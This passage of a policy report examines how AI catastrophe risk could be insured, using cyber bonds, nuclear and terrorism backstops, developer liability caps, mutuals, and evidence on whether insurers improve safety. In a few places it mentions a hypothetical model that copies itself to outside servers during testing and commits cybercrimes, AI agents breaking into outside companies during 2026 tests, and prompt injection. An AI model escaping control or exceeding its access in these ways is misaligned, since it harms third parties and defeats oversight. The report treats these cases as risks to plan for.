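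Prices could still be informative about smaller disasters. If five developers sold bonds with the same size, length and trigger in the same week, a higher spread for one of them would suggest that investors thought it more dangerous. A sharp fall in a bond's resale price after an incident would suggest that investors had raised their estimate of the risk. Even this limited use would need active trading, but the Geneva Association found little resale of cyber bonds and a narrow group of investors. If most of these investors relied on the same modelling firm, the price would mainly reflect that firm's estimate.

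The proposed safety index could also make the bonds' coupons less informative. If a formula set each developer's surcharge, differences between coupons would partly reflect the formula instead of investors' judgement. The bonds would be more useful for ranking developers than for estimating the probability of a catastrophe, but even the ranking would be useful only if investors set the whole spread.

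### Cyber bonds and AI by late 2026

Beazley sponsored the first cyber catastrophe bond in January 2023. *How important is liquidity to accessing ILS capital* explains that most catastrophe bonds are issued under Rule 144A, an American rule that lets large institutions trade them. Cyber bonds of this type provided $1.235 billion of cover at the end of 2025, up from $785 million a year earlier. The growth came from existing sponsors. The rating agency S&P counted three public cyber bonds in 2025, none from a new sponsor, and Artemis quotes S&P's analysts as saying that Axis and Swiss Re looked unlikely to renew theirs. Artemis' *Beazley returns with $200m target for fifth PoleStar Re cyber catastrophe bond* reported on 23 November 2026 that Beazley was seeking at least another $200 million.

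Investors have also begun to take on other man-made risks. Artemis reports that in 2026 the insurer AXA XL obtained $67.5 million of protection from the first catastrophe bond to cover terrorism in the United States. The same $67.5 million also covers named storms. An insurer could likewise combine AI and storm risk in one bond. That might make the bond easier to sell, but nobody could tell from its coupon how much investors were charging for the AI risk.

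Catastrophe bonds for AI data centres differ from bonds for losses caused by AI models. Singh, in *Why insurers are turning to hedge funds*, reports that insurers have considered issuing up to $1 billion of cover for one data centre or a group of them, mainly against earthquakes and hurricanes. Such a bond would pay if a storm destroyed the computers, but would usually pay nothing if a model running on them caused a bank to fail.

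Cyber bonds may already cover some AI losses, because an insurer's claims from a cyberattack can count towards the bond's payout threshold whether or not the attacker used AI. In July 2026 the investment manager Man Group argued that existing cyber bonds should be well protected from the effects of models like Anthropic's Mythos, according to Artemis' *Catastrophe bonds and insurance-linked securities news*. Most of these bonds pay only when a single event causes very large losses, so thousands of small AI-assisted attacks would not trigger them. That protection is weaker for the $150 million bond Chubb sold in late 2025, the first tradable cyber bond to add up losses from separate events. A single AI-assisted attack on a major cloud company could trigger both kinds of bond.

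## Industry mutuals, compulsory cover and government backstops

OpenAI has reportedly obtained $300 million of AI cover, less than a sixtieth of the damage from a $20 billion AI accident. Trout doubts that private insurers provide more than about $20 billion to any one company in any industry. The developer, its competitors, taxpayers or the victims would bear any losses beyond what insurers and bond investors cover. The United States already has schemes for dividing such losses from nuclear accidents and terrorism, and most proposals for AI borrow from one of them.

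### A $20 billion nuclear accident

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 to help start a nuclear power industry. The Act makes reactor owners responsible for all damages that courts award to the public and requires them to waive most of their legal defences after a severe release of radiation. In return, it caps their liability, as the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) explains.

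Each nuclear plant site must first carry $500 million of liability insurance, the most the market offers. The average premium in 2025 was about $1.5 million per site, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. That is 0.3% of the limit, whereas Trout expects insurers to charge AI developers 6 to 10% for catastrophe cover.

If damages exceed $500 million, the owners of all large reactors share the excess equally, whoever caused the accident. They pay up to about $158 million per reactor in "retrospective premiums", which are due only after an accident. A surcharge can add another 5%. The online edition of American federal regulations (eCFR) still listed the same basic amounts in August 2026. The table uses the NRC's 2025 count of 95 participating reactors.

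| Source of money | Who pays | Share of a $20 billion loss |
|---|---|---|
| Liability insurance for the site | American Nuclear Insurers | $0.50 billion |
| Retrospective premiums | Owners of all 95 reactors | $15.01 billion |
| 5% surcharge | The same owners | $0.75 billion |
| Anything further | Whoever Congress decides | $3.74 billion |

If the owner of the damaged reactor had no others, it would pay about $166 million towards the public's losses, less than 1% of the total. It would also lose its plant, which is a strong reason to take care, but the owners of the other reactors would pay nearly all of the industry's share.

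Victims might wait a long time for their money. An owner can't owe more than about $24.7 million per reactor in one year, so the full retrospective premiums would take about seven years to collect. Once payments passed roughly $2.3 billion, a federal court would have to approve a plan for deciding which claims to pay first.

Each owner must show the NRC every year that it could pay its share, for example with a letter of credit. If an owner refuses to pay after an accident, the eCFR allows the NRC to pay on the owner's behalf, claim the owner's property, and suspend or revoke the owner's licence.

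Trout and colleagues describe the government as the third layer of the scheme. The government protects reactor owners from damages above the cap, but the law commits Congress only to consider further compensation for victims, and doesn't specify where the money would come from.

No accident has yet been expensive enough to draw on the shared layer. The most expensive so far, at Three Mile Island in 1979, cost insurers about $71 million of the $140 million in private cover then available. Adjusters gave evacuated families money for living expenses within days, so the scheme has worked well for a small loss. The Fukushima disaster in Japan caused more than $90 billion of damage to the public. The Congressional Research Service calculates that a similar accident at three American reactors would have a liability limit of $47.8 billion, which would leave Congress to decide what to do about the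 other half of the damage.

### How the terrorism programme divides a loss

The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, which Congress passed after insurers withdrew cover in 2001, requires insurers to offer terrorism cover and commits the government to share large losses. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Reauthorization of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002*, the government pays only if the Treasury certifies an attack that caused more than $5 million of losses and the industry's terrorism losses for the year exceed $200 million. Each insurer then bears a deductible equal to 20% of its premiums in the eligible types of insurance, and the Treasury pays 80% of its losses above that. Once total insured losses reach $100 billion, neither the government nor the insurers have to pay any more.

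Suppose an attack causes $20 billion of insured losses, divided equally among ten insurers that each collect $4 billion in eligible premiums. Each insurer loses $2 billion and has a deductible of $800 million. The Treasury pays each insurer 80% of the remaining $1.2 billion, or $960 million. In total, the Treasury initially pays $9.6 billion and the insurers pay $10.4 billion. If each insurer collected twice as much in premiums but had the same losses, the deductibles would double and the Treasury would pay only $3.2 billion.

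The government charges nothing in advance for this protection. After an attack, it can recover money through surcharges on business insurance policies, and must do so if insurers' own share of the losses is below a set amount. Businesses that had nothing to do with the attack could therefore pay part of the bill. Under Price-Anderson, by contrast, most of the money comes from the industry that creates the danger.

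Free cover can also encourage insurers to take too much risk. An insurer with a $1 billion deductible, for example, would bear $1.2 billion of a $2 billion loss from an attack on one city. If it doubled its business there, the same attack could cause a $4 billion loss, but the insurer would bear only $1.6 billion, a third more than before.

Trout cites a 2011 study by Erwann Michel-Kerjan and Paul Raschky as evidence that the programme created moral hazard among insurers, compared with similar programmes in other developed countries. The study is useful evidence of how a backstop can affect insurers, but weaker evidence of whether building owners became careless. Comparisons between countries are also hard to interpret because their insurance markets and terrorist threats differ.

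The Congressional Research Service (2026) reports that the Treasury has never certified an attack or paid a claim under the federal terrorism insurance programme. Insurance Journal's *Bill to Extend Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop Introduced in Senate Committee* (2026) quotes a trade group as saying that the programme has operated at "virtually no cost to taxpayers". That is therefore true, but it is little evidence of what the government's promise to pay is worth.

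### Making the developer liable, up to a cap

Trout's *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes liability rules for AI that closely follow those for nuclear power. They would apply to "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. The model's developer would have to pay even if it had not been negligent (strict liability). Victims could not sue anyone else in the supply chain (exclusive liability), and the law would cap the developer's liability (limited liability).

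Making developers exclusively liable would help insurers. If patients could sue a hospital, a software company and a model developer over the same failure, insurers would have to keep capital ready for all three. If only the developer could be sued, insurers could concentrate their capital there, and the parties would spend less on arguing about who was responsible. Trout also thinks developers can usually prevent such accidents more cheaply than anyone else.

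Trout begins his case for a cap by noting that bankruptcy already limits a company's liability in practice. A company that owes more than it owns is "judgment-proof", because no court can make it pay the rest. A legal cap set well above the company's assets, combined with compulsory insurance, could therefore leave victims better off. Trout doubts that a cap much above $200 billion would make developers more careful, and thinks it would mainly make them do less.

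A developer may still be unable to pay damages up to its liability cap. If private insurers can supply at most $20 billion, a developer with a $200 billion cap could insure no more than a tenth of its possible liability. A company the size of Alphabet or Microsoft could pay much of the rest, but a start-up whose main assets were its models and staff probably could not, especially after a disaster had made those models worthless.

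The rules would also depend on how lawmakers define the events they cover, which Trout leaves open. He suggests that the definition could be based on the amount of damage, the type of technical failure, the threat involved or the people and property affected. Including events that "easily could have" caused a catastrophe would cover some accidents that did little harm, and lawyers would argue over how close each had come. A bank that ignored warnings about its AI agent might escape liability altogether, even though it could have prevented the loss by switching the agent off.

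### Compulsory cover that nobody sells

In his 2025 paper, Trout proposes requiring the few companies that develop the most advanced models to buy at least about $2 billion of catastrophe cover. The policies could not contain the usual exclusions for infrastructure failure and biological attacks, and the insurers would need a strong credit rating. A captive owned by a single developer would not qualify, so OpenAI and Anthropic could not meet the requirement with the captives they have reportedly considered setting up. Trout's employer could benefit from a law that made AI insurance more common.

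Trout expects that if the law allowed captives, the largest developers would insure themselves and smaller ones would struggle to find cover. He contrasts his plan with requiring many AI companies to carry about $100 million of cover each, with exclusions. Insurers would probably sell those policies but leave out the disasters that worry him most.

Trout expects few insurers to offer much more than $500 million in cover, so his own insurance requirement could halt AI development if nothing else changed. He proposes encouraging developers to form a mutual and threatening them with a joint underwriting association if they don't. Regulators set up such an association to make insurers provide cover together when the market fails to. Trout expects it to charge more than a mutual, which would return any surplus to its members.

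His model for the mutual is Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), which American nuclear companies own. NEIL's main product covers the cost of stabilising and cleaning up a damaged reactor. The NRC requires at least $1.06 billion of this cover at each site, and NEIL is the only company that provides it. Claims from the public go through the Price-Anderson scheme instead. AI developers would need cover for such claims, so a mutual that provided it would resemble NEIL more in its ownership than in its insurance.

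A mutual could make $2 billion of cover much cheaper. Suppose five developers each need that amount and are unlikely to have a disaster in the same year. If each contributes $400 million, the mutual can pay one full claim. At a 10% cost of capital, the contribution costs each member $40 million a year, compared with $200 million if each set aside $2 billion alone. Expected claims and expenses would add to that cost.

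The saving disappears if one flaw affects several members. An attack that worked on all five members' models could lead to $10 billion of claims against a $2 billion fund. The members might also be unable to refill the fund, since the same disaster could cause their revenues and share prices to collapse.

Five developers are also far too few to fund a shared layer like Price-Anderson's at its present rates. At $158 million each, they would raise $790 million. Each would have to pay $3 billion to match the $15 billion that 95 reactors would provide.

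### Charging competitors or punishing near misses

Another proposal, which Trout and colleagues call residual liability, would hold the rest of the industry liable for what a bankrupt developer could not pay. If a developer caused $20 billion of damage but had only $8 billion, four competitors might each owe $3 billion. Competitors would have a strong interest in stopping a reckless company before it caused an accident, but they would have less power to do so than nuclear companies, which can inspect one another's plants through an industry body that every member of NEIL must join.

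Under the same rule, a developer with an excellent safety record could go bankrupt because of a competitor's accident. Its unpaid share would then fall on the remaining three, which could spread the financial crisis to them. Companies could avoid the risk by moving abroad, where an American court might find it hard to collect.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor and one of Trout's co-authors, would instead expand punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation. A developer that caused an accident would also pay for the larger disaster the accident nearly became. He aims to make developers pay in advance for catastrophes, including extinction, that would be too large for anyone to pay for afterwards.

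For example, suppose that releasing a model creates a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion, and a 1 in 10 chance of a related accident causing $100 million of damage. The expected cost of the disaster is $1 billion. Because the smaller accident has only a 1 in 10 chance of happening, a court would have to add $10 billion in punitive damages after it, a hundred times the actual harm, for the developer to pay $1 billion on average. If the jury thought the chance of disaster was only 1 in 10,000, it would add $1 billion.

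Trout (2024) raises four objections to such awards in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*. The awards would be new and might violate the constitutional right to due process. Courts might not find smaller harms that reliably indicate a greater danger. Their estimates of that danger would vary widely. Developers might also respond by hiring better lawyers instead of improving safety. The example gives some support to the objection about estimates, since the award changes tenfold depending on a probability that nobody can measure.

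Punitive damages would also make developers harder to insure, and Trout and colleagues mention limiting or barring them for that reason. Weil's approach, unlike an ordinary premium, could make developers pay for the risk of extinction. But unless the law directed otherwise, the damages would go to the people harmed in the near miss and not be kept for victims of a later catastrophe.

### A government that charges in advance

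Trout instead proposes a compulsory government programme that would protect developers from liability for commercially uninsurable disasters in return for a fee on each large training run. The fee would depend on the computing power used, adjusted for improvements in software, and on estimates of the risk from a survey of experts.

The survey would use the Bayesian Truth Serum, which rewards answers that are more common than respondents predicted. Suppose the experts predicted that only 15% of them would put the chance of a certain disaster above 1%, but 30% did. Those 30% would earn a bonus. In theory, people do best by answering honestly, provided they expect enough others to be honest too.

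AI developers would be among the respondents because they know things that outsiders do not, but they would have a reason to understate the danger. Trout suggests ignoring a company's answers when calculating its own fee. Each developer could then gain by exaggerating the risks of its competitors' models, so he would make sure that most respondents were independent experts and would fine anyone who colluded.

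Even honest experts may all overlook the same danger, and then their answers will agree and the method will reward them for agreeing. Officials would also choose the questions, so the fee would leave out any disaster they had not thought to ask about. Trout accepts that the method needs more testing.

The fees would pay for safety research. Developers would contribute to the projects they preferred, and the government would add more money to those with more contributors. In the standard formula, called quadratic financing, a project's total funding is the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. If one company gives $4 million, the government adds nothing. If four companies give $1 million each, the government adds $12 million, for a total of $16 million.

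Trout and colleagues also sketch a simpler backstop, in which private insurers and the industry would pay first and the government would cover the remaining losses. In return, the government could demand better security, more openness or a premium. It could also give insurers summary scores from its classified tests of AI models, which no private evaluator could produce.

The table shows who would pay for a disaster under each proposal.

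| Proposal | Pays first | Pays last | Main way it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict, limited and exclusive liability | Developer or its insurer | Victims or taxpayers, above the cap | Nobody agrees which events qualify |
| Compulsory $2 billion policy | Insurer | Developer, then unpaid victims | No insurer sells it |
| Industry mutual | The mutual's fund | Developer or members, depending on its rules | One flaw hits several members |
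| Residual liability | Developer at fault | Its competitors | One bankruptcy causes others |
| Punitive damages for near misses | Developer, before the disaster | Unpaid victims | Courts misjudge the danger |
| Government indemnity with fees | Government, using fees already paid | Taxpayers | Fees are too low |
| Layered backstop | Private insurers, then the industry | Taxpayers | Insurers take too much risk |

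### How far the nuclear comparison holds

Nuclear power and advanced AI both have few companies to insure, little claims history and a small chance of an enormous loss. In either industry, a single accident could also damage public trust in the whole industry, which gives competitors a reason to cooperate. These similarities support the case for a specialised insurer.

The differences between reactors and AI models matter more for a scheme that has to decide who pays. A reactor stays in one place under one licensed owner, whereas a developer can copy a model to thousands of computers. If the developer publishes the model, strangers can modify it and run it anywhere. Exclusive liability could then make the developer pay for a disaster caused by a version it had never seen, but if the law excused the developer, victims might have nobody to sue.

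A release of radiation is also much easier to identify than an AI accident. All American property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents, because Price-Anderson covers them, and insurers can usually tell whether a claim is nuclear. A similar division for AI would raise the same problem as AI exclusions, because insurers would have to separate AI's part in a loss from other causes. Victims could go unpaid if their own insurer blamed AI and the developer's insurer blamed something else.

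Even counting AI accidents would be difficult. Price-Anderson would raise far more for a disaster at three reactors than at one, because its shared layer applies to each. If a faulty model caused losses at thousands of companies, the number of caps that applied would also depend on what counts as one event, which is already a familiar dispute. The law would have to settle this in advance to avoid an expensive dispute after the disaster.

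Licensees' promise to pay after an accident is believable because the NRC can withdraw their licences. Without a similar power over AI developers, a government would have to collect more money beforehand or require bank guarantees. It could require a licence for training the largest models, but that would be a much larger change than an insurance law.

### Objections to a backstop

The oldest complaint about the Price-Anderson Act is that its liability cap subsidizes nuclear power, making it look cheaper than it is because companies don't pay the full cost of the worst accidents they could cause. Supporters reply that the act gives victims a secure source of money, whereas an ordinary lawsuit might pay them later or not at all. Both can be right, since a scheme can pay victims reliably and still charge the industry too little.

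For AI, the size of the subsidy would be guesswork. If a developer had a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $50 billion of damage, and the government covered everything above $20 billion, the government's guarantee would be worth $30 million a year, or $300 million if the chance were 1 in 100. Trout and colleagues point out that Price-Anderson has earned the government a modest surplus, but here too, years without a disaster are weak evidence of the subsidy's size.

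A backstop could also make developers and their insurers less careful. Trout replies that governments already provide one implicitly, because they can't credibly refuse to help after a major disaster. Economists call the resulting carelessness "charity hazard". On this view, governments would do better to make the backstop explicit and charge developers for it.

That reply is convincing only if the price depends on how safely each company behaves. Price-Anderson's original indemnity fees depended on each plant's power output, so an owner could not reduce them by running the plant more safely. The government later phased out most of this indemnity and made the industry share more of the risk, but it still indemnifies small reactors. An operator whose reactors each produce less than 100 megawatts needs at most $74 million of insurance, and the government pays for further damage up to a total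 of $560 million.

The rule for small reactors is also relevant to the concern that compulsory insurance would protect established AI companies from new competitors. A giant might be able to afford a $200 million premium that a start-up could not. Trout would limit the requirement to the most advanced developers, and suggests that cover could increase with a company's activity if the law included smaller ones. Lighter requirements would help newcomers, but could leave taxpayers with more of the risk from the companies least able to pay for an accident. A mutual owned by established developers might also set unfair terms for new members, so regulators would probably need to supervise its premiums.

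Temporary backstops are hard to end. Trout recommends giving an AI programme an expiry date, like that of the terrorism insurance programme. Congress meant the terrorism programme to last three years but has extended it four times, most recently to the end of 2027. The Congressional Research Service's *The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA)* finds that efforts to develop a private replacement have had little apparent success. The expiry dates gave Congress opportunities to reduce the government's share, but each time insurers and property owners could also warn that ending the programme would stop construction.

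### Changes to government programmes in 2026

In 2026, American lawmakers were working on another extension of the terrorism programme. The House of Representatives voted 373 to 15 to continue it for seven more years and sent the bill to the Senate, according to IA Magazine's *House Passes Terrorism Insurance Reauthorization*. The U.S. Senate's *Terrorism Risk Insurance Program Reauthorization Act of 2026*, introduced in April, would also extend the programme to 2034.

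The House committee voted 49 to 2 against an amendment that would have made insurers bear more of the cost of the federal terrorism insurance programme. According to the Casualty Actuarial Society's *The TRIA Challenge Revisited*, the amendment would have raised the programme's trigger to $250 million, cut the government's share of losses from 80% to 70%, and required a study of an annual fee for insurers. The vote is a discouraging precedent for anyone who hopes to start an AI backstop cheaply and charge insurers for it later.

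The Treasury also asked for comments by May on whether to change the programme to encourage insurance against cyber-related terrorism, according to PolicyRisk's *Treasury's Annual Checkup on Terrorism Risk Insurance*. The possibilities included changes to the types of insurance covered, insurers' deductibles and the government's share. Such changes could matter for an AI-assisted attack on a power grid if the Treasury certified it as terrorism, but they would not help if an AI agent brought down the grid by mistake.

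## Whether insurance makes AI developers more careful

Supporters of compulsory insurance want it to prevent AI disasters as well as pay for them. They expect insurers to inspect developers, charge safer ones less and refuse to cover reckless ones, an idea legal scholars call "regulation by insurance". Critics reply that a developer with insurance has less to lose from an accident, and that insurers rarely know enough to make up for this. Most of the evidence about regulation by insurance comes from cars, pollution, nuclear power and cyberattacks.

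### A weaker incentive against a stronger one

In theory, a rational company that had to pay for all the harm it caused would take every precaution that cost less than the harm it prevented. Trout's model starts from the reasons real companies take less care than this, such as bankruptcy, competition and overconfidence. Insurance further weakens the incentive to take care, through moral hazard, but insurers' own efforts can strengthen it. If those efforts outweigh the moral hazard, companies are more careful than they would be uninsured. Trout calls this a net regulatory effect.

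Insurers have several ways to make AI developers more careful. They can leave part of each loss with the customer, vary premiums with the risk, inspect premises, and make cover conditional on particular safeguards. They can also pay for safety research or lobby for stricter laws, as American car insurers did for airbags.

This hypothetical example shows how the two effects compete. A developer with $5 billion of assets has a 1% chance each year of causing $10 billion of damage to other people. A precaution costing $30 million a year would halve that chance. The precaution is worth taking because it would prevent an average of $50 million of damage a year. The table shows what the precaution would save the developer, assuming that a premium based on risk equals the insurer's expected claims.

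| Developer's insurance | Annual saving from the precaution | Worth $30 million to the developer? |
|---|---|---|
| None | $25 million | No |
| $2 billion, premium ignores safety | $25 million | No |
| $2 billion, premium based on risk | $35 million | Yes |
| $10 billion, premium ignores safety | Nothing | No |
| $10 billion, premium gives credit for half the improvement | $25 million | No |
| $10 billion, premium based on risk | $50 million | Yes |

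The $2 billion policy creates no moral hazard here, even if the premium ignores safety, because the accident would bankrupt the developer with or without insurance. For a $2 billion accident, the same policy would leave the developer with no financial reason to take care. Limited cover may therefore weaken the incentive to prevent large accidents more than the incentive to prevent the very largest ones.

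Insurance can make developers more careful only if the law makes them pay for the damage they cause. The Institute for Law & AI's comments, *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier* (2025), criticise a draft Californian policy report for suggesting that insurance could make companies bear their costs without liability. If victims can't sue successfully, a liability insurer expects few claims and has little reason to inspect developers.

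Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* points out that once damages exceed a company's assets and insurance, the company has no financial reason to reduce them. Such a company with a $2 billion policy would gain nothing by reducing the damage from an accident from $10 billion to $8 billion, and neither would its insurer.

### Why Trout expects most from disasters that hit strangers

If a coding agent keeps damaging customers' software, the customers will switch to another product, so the developer has a reason to fix the agent whatever the law says. People who never bought the product can't put that pressure on the developer. If the accident is also rare, the developer may never see a warning. Trout therefore expects insurance to make the most difference where an accident is catastrophic and the victims are third parties. His example is a model that copies itself to outside servers during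 testing and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down.

He had treated bankruptcy as the main problem, but changed his mind after comparing developers' finances with a $20 billion liability. Based on 2025 figures, a liability of that size could have ruined many start-ups, but Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars. He also doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash in case of an accident.

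He thinks competition matters more. Developers have little reason to spend time on dangers that may never materialise if they believe the first to build a much more powerful AI will dominate the market. Competitors can also copy safety research. Suppose a new method costs $100 million and would save each of five developers $40 million. None would pay for it alone, but an insurer that covered all five could save $200 million in claims. All developers would also suffer if one company's accident turned the public against AI.

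Trout's psychological argument is that founders and managers tend to give catastrophic risks too little weight. Founders of technology start-ups tend to be optimistic and overconfident, and a race to release powerful systems favours whoever thinks the danger is smallest, a version of the winner's curse. Managers often hold their jobs for only a few years and have to report profits every quarter, so they can neglect an accident that will probably happen after they leave. An annual premium makes them pay for that risk now. Trout thinks insurers are better placed to judge such risks because they have long experience of disasters and because regulators check whether insurers could survive one.

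The premium corrects a founder's optimism only if the underwriter estimates the risk better than the founder does, and underwriters have no record of AI catastrophes either. Their advantage is that they can be required to look for the danger. However, Trout cites research suggesting that underwriters may underprice policies to win business now and leave the losses to their successors. Overconfident founders are also likely to buy too little insurance, which is one of Trout's reasons for making it compulsory.

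Evidence from pollution insurance offers some support for Trout's view. In the studies he cites, cover for small, frequent pollution sometimes made companies less careful and at best helped a little, while cover for oil spills and leaking storage tanks seemed to reduce harm. But leaking tanks rarely cause disasters of the size Trout is considering, which start at $100 million. Some of this evidence also comes from companies that could escape their debts through bankruptcy, the problem he considers least important at the largest AI developers.

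### Electrical products, cars and nuclear plants

Insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to manage the new hazards of electricity, and it became known for testing products against written safety standards. A shared laboratory spares each insurer from testing every lamp and cable, and gives manufacturers a clear target. Trout and colleagues want similar standards for AI agents. Agents are harder to test than lamps, which leave the factory much like the one in the laboratory, because an agent can change when its developer updates the model or a customer connects it to new software. A certificate could therefore be out of date within weeks.

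The evidence from car insurance is mixed. Trout cites one study that found strong evidence of moral hazard after more drivers bought insurance. In another, drivers who let their insurer monitor them in return for a possible discount were already safer than average, and became 30% safer once monitoring began. This second study separates the effect of monitoring from the tendency of careful drivers to volunteer for it. American car insurers also jointly fund an institute that publishes crash-safety ratings, which a single insurer would have less reason to pay for.

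Nuclear insurance is the closest precedent for what Trout proposes for AI. American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers and inspects plants, but it was already providing liability cover to Three Mile Island's operator when the 1979 accident happened. Nobody can say how many other accidents it had prevented by then. After the accident, plant owners realised that one company's accident could ruin them all, and set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. The institute inspects plants, compares their performance and puts pressure on the worst. The insurer NEIL requires all its members to join the institute and uses the institute's inspections to set premiums.

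Trout regards this as an unusually successful case of an industry policing itself, but the institute relied on the federal regulator as well as on premiums and peer pressure. It once forced out a plant owner's chief executive and chief operating officer by passing damaging information to the regulator, which could withdraw the company's licence. Regulators also tightened their rules after the accident. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the later improvement came from insurance.

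In medicine, the Closed Claims Project pooled data from malpractice claims and turned them into advice for doctors. Trout and colleagues credit it with helping to reduce deaths sharply while making insurance easier to get. But the project had many similar claims to learn from, which insurers of AI catastrophes do not have.

### The case against, from cyber insurance

The legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz set out their doubts in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022). According to Trout, they accept that insurance sometimes reduces harm and that specialised insurers can be good at it. But they argue that insurers also underprice policies to gain customers, fail to cooperate, and encourage box-ticking or the concealment of information. Competition can also discourage insurers from making customers safer. If an insurer spends $1 million on improvements that cut a customer's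 expected claims by $500,000 a year, it needs two years to recover the money, but a competitor can offer the safer customer a lower price after one year.

Schwarcz later applied the argument to AI with Josephine Wolff. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), they argue that cyber insurers have done little to reduce their customers' risk in more than twenty years. Companies had to report breaches of personal data but could keep most other attacks secret, so insurers initially had little data on other attacks and rarely covered them. Attackers then changed their methods, and an unexpected surge in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 led insurers to double or triple many premiums. If the surge began in 2019, Covid-19 can't fully explain it, though Trout's account of cyber insurers' bad years tends to suggest that it does.

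Insurers also struggled to tell careful companies from careless ones. Most rely on long questionnaires, partly because brokers and customers resist anything more intrusive. A company whose staff need both a password and a code to read email can truthfully answer that it uses multi-factor authentication, even if an old administrator account needs only a password. Insurers therefore base most premiums on revenue or industry, so a company that spends more on security may not get a lower premium.

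After an attack, insurers supply lawyers to oversee the investigation. The lawyers sometimes avoid recording which safeguards were in place, in case the victim's customers sue and obtain the record. This may reduce the insurer's payout, but it also deprives the insurer of evidence about which safeguards work. Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurers to behave similarly, and perhaps to demand safeguards that look good in court but do little to prevent accidents. They are more hopeful about self-driving cars, whose crashes are visible and could become frequent enough to analyse.

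Multi-factor authentication is the main example on the other side. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits insurers' nervousness about cyberattacks in the 2010s with helping to make it standard. Schwarcz and Wolff say many insurers require it but often lack good evidence about which controls are most effective. Both accounts could be right, since an insurer can spread a useful precaution without knowing how useful it is. Companies had other reasons to adopt multi-factor authentication, so its popularity is only weak evidence of insurers' influence.

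### How well the replies answer the critics

Trout accepts that insurers may be unable to measure how carefully each AI developer behaves, but argues that a crude premium can still make a company do less of a dangerous activity. For example, an insurer that can't tell good drivers from bad ones can still charge by the mile, and people will drive less.

Whether insurance makes AI developers more careful depends on what the insurer charges for. A developer that must buy $2 billion of cover at 6 to 10% of the limit pays $120 million to $200 million a year whether it trains one large model or ten, so the premium gives it no reason to train fewer. A premium based on revenue would rise with sales but not with dangerous work on unreleased models. The AI agents that broke into outside companies in 2026 did so during tests. A charge for each large training run or each hour of agent testing would track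 the risk more closely, though still crudely.

Trout's second reply is that insurers can impose conditions without calculating a precise discount. In the earlier example, an insurer could refuse to cover the developer unless it took the $30 million precaution. He suggests that AI insurers could require defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system reads. This answers the difficulty of pricing well, but it does little to answer Schwarcz and Wolff's point that nobody agrees on which AI safeguards work, because an insurer could just as easily require a useless one.

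An insurer's conditions also fail if the customer can find a less demanding insurer. Trout thinks a single specialised insurer would solve this problem and would keep more of the benefit from safety research. He cites studies in which insurers with a monopoly invested more in preventing losses. However, a monopoly could make mistakes that no competitor would correct. If it required the wrong test, every developer would spend money on passing it.

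To discourage concealment, the law should make developers strictly liable, meaning liable for harm their models cause even if they were not careless. Under a negligence rule, victims must prove the developer was careless, so a memo about an ignored warning can decide the case. Victims would not need the memo to win under strict liability, so the developer would gain less by hiding it. Trout adds that courts often judge negligence by an industry's usual practice, so a monopoly insurer might prefer that practice to stay lax. Strict liability would remove this motive, but developers would still have a reason to hide evidence that their model caused the harm, and punitive damages would give them a reason to hide carelessness too.

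### What AI insurers ask for now

CSIS says insurers are "regulating by withdrawal" by excluding AI risks from coverage instead of setting safety conditions. An exclusion creates no moral hazard, because it leaves the company to bear the excluded losses, but it also gives the insurer no reason to inspect the company.

Trout and colleagues recommend a more active approach. Underwriters would review a customer's safeguards and any audit of its systems against a recognised standard. They would require regular performance tests and red teaming, and sometimes "chaos testing", in which testers deliberately break part of a system to see how the rest responds. After a serious incident, the customer might have to provide a structured technical report before the insurer settled a major claim. These reports would address the gap in evidence that Schwarcz and Wolff found in cyber insurance, unless lawyers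 kept the important findings out of them.

These are mostly recommendations, and there is little public evidence of how many insurers follow them. AIUC, Trout's employer, sells insurance alongside its own standard for AI agents. An insurer that pays claims has a reason to make its standard effective, but that reason is weaker if it earns fees while others bear most of the losses. Trout and AIUC's founders, Dattani and Kvist, make the wider case for AI insurance in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, comparing it with the fire insurance that Benjamin Franklin promoted in Philadelphia.

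Underwriters may also see little need to demand more. Nearly half of those surveyed at Lloyd's thought their customers managed AI risks adequately, according to Trout and colleagues. In another survey, only one in five businesses reported mature controls on autonomous agents. The surveys had different respondents, and "adequate" is a lower standard than "mature", so the gap may be smaller than it appears.

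No public study appears to show that AI insurance has reduced losses. Most of the policies are too new to tell, and simply comparing insured companies with uninsured ones would be misleading anyway, because companies that agree to an audit are probably already more careful. Researchers could follow the driving study and measure each company's error rate before and after the insurer's checks began.

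They would also have to count total harm. About 60% of business leaders in a survey cited by Trout and colleagues said they had slowed their use of AI because they feared errors. If insurance led companies to use AI twice as much while errors per task fell by 30%, total errors would rise by 40%. The extra use might still be worth the added errors, but insurance can encourage adoption without reducing the number of people harmed.

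### What would have to be true for frontier developers

Insurance would make the most advanced AI developers more careful only if courts held them liable for catastrophic harm to strangers, preferably without requiring proof of negligence. The policies would also have to cover those catastrophes without the usual exclusions, because an insurer has no financial reason to prevent a loss it has excluded.

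The insurer would also need enough of its own money at stake. People in the industry told Trout that policies with limits above about $100 million get much more attention than smaller ones.

Inspectors would need access to unreleased models, internal tests and records of near misses, and enough expertise to understand them. Most people with that expertise work for the developers. Trout suggests developers could lend engineers to a mutual, as nuclear companies have done with their inspection body. The engineers would understand the systems, but might hesitate to fail an employer they would soon return to.

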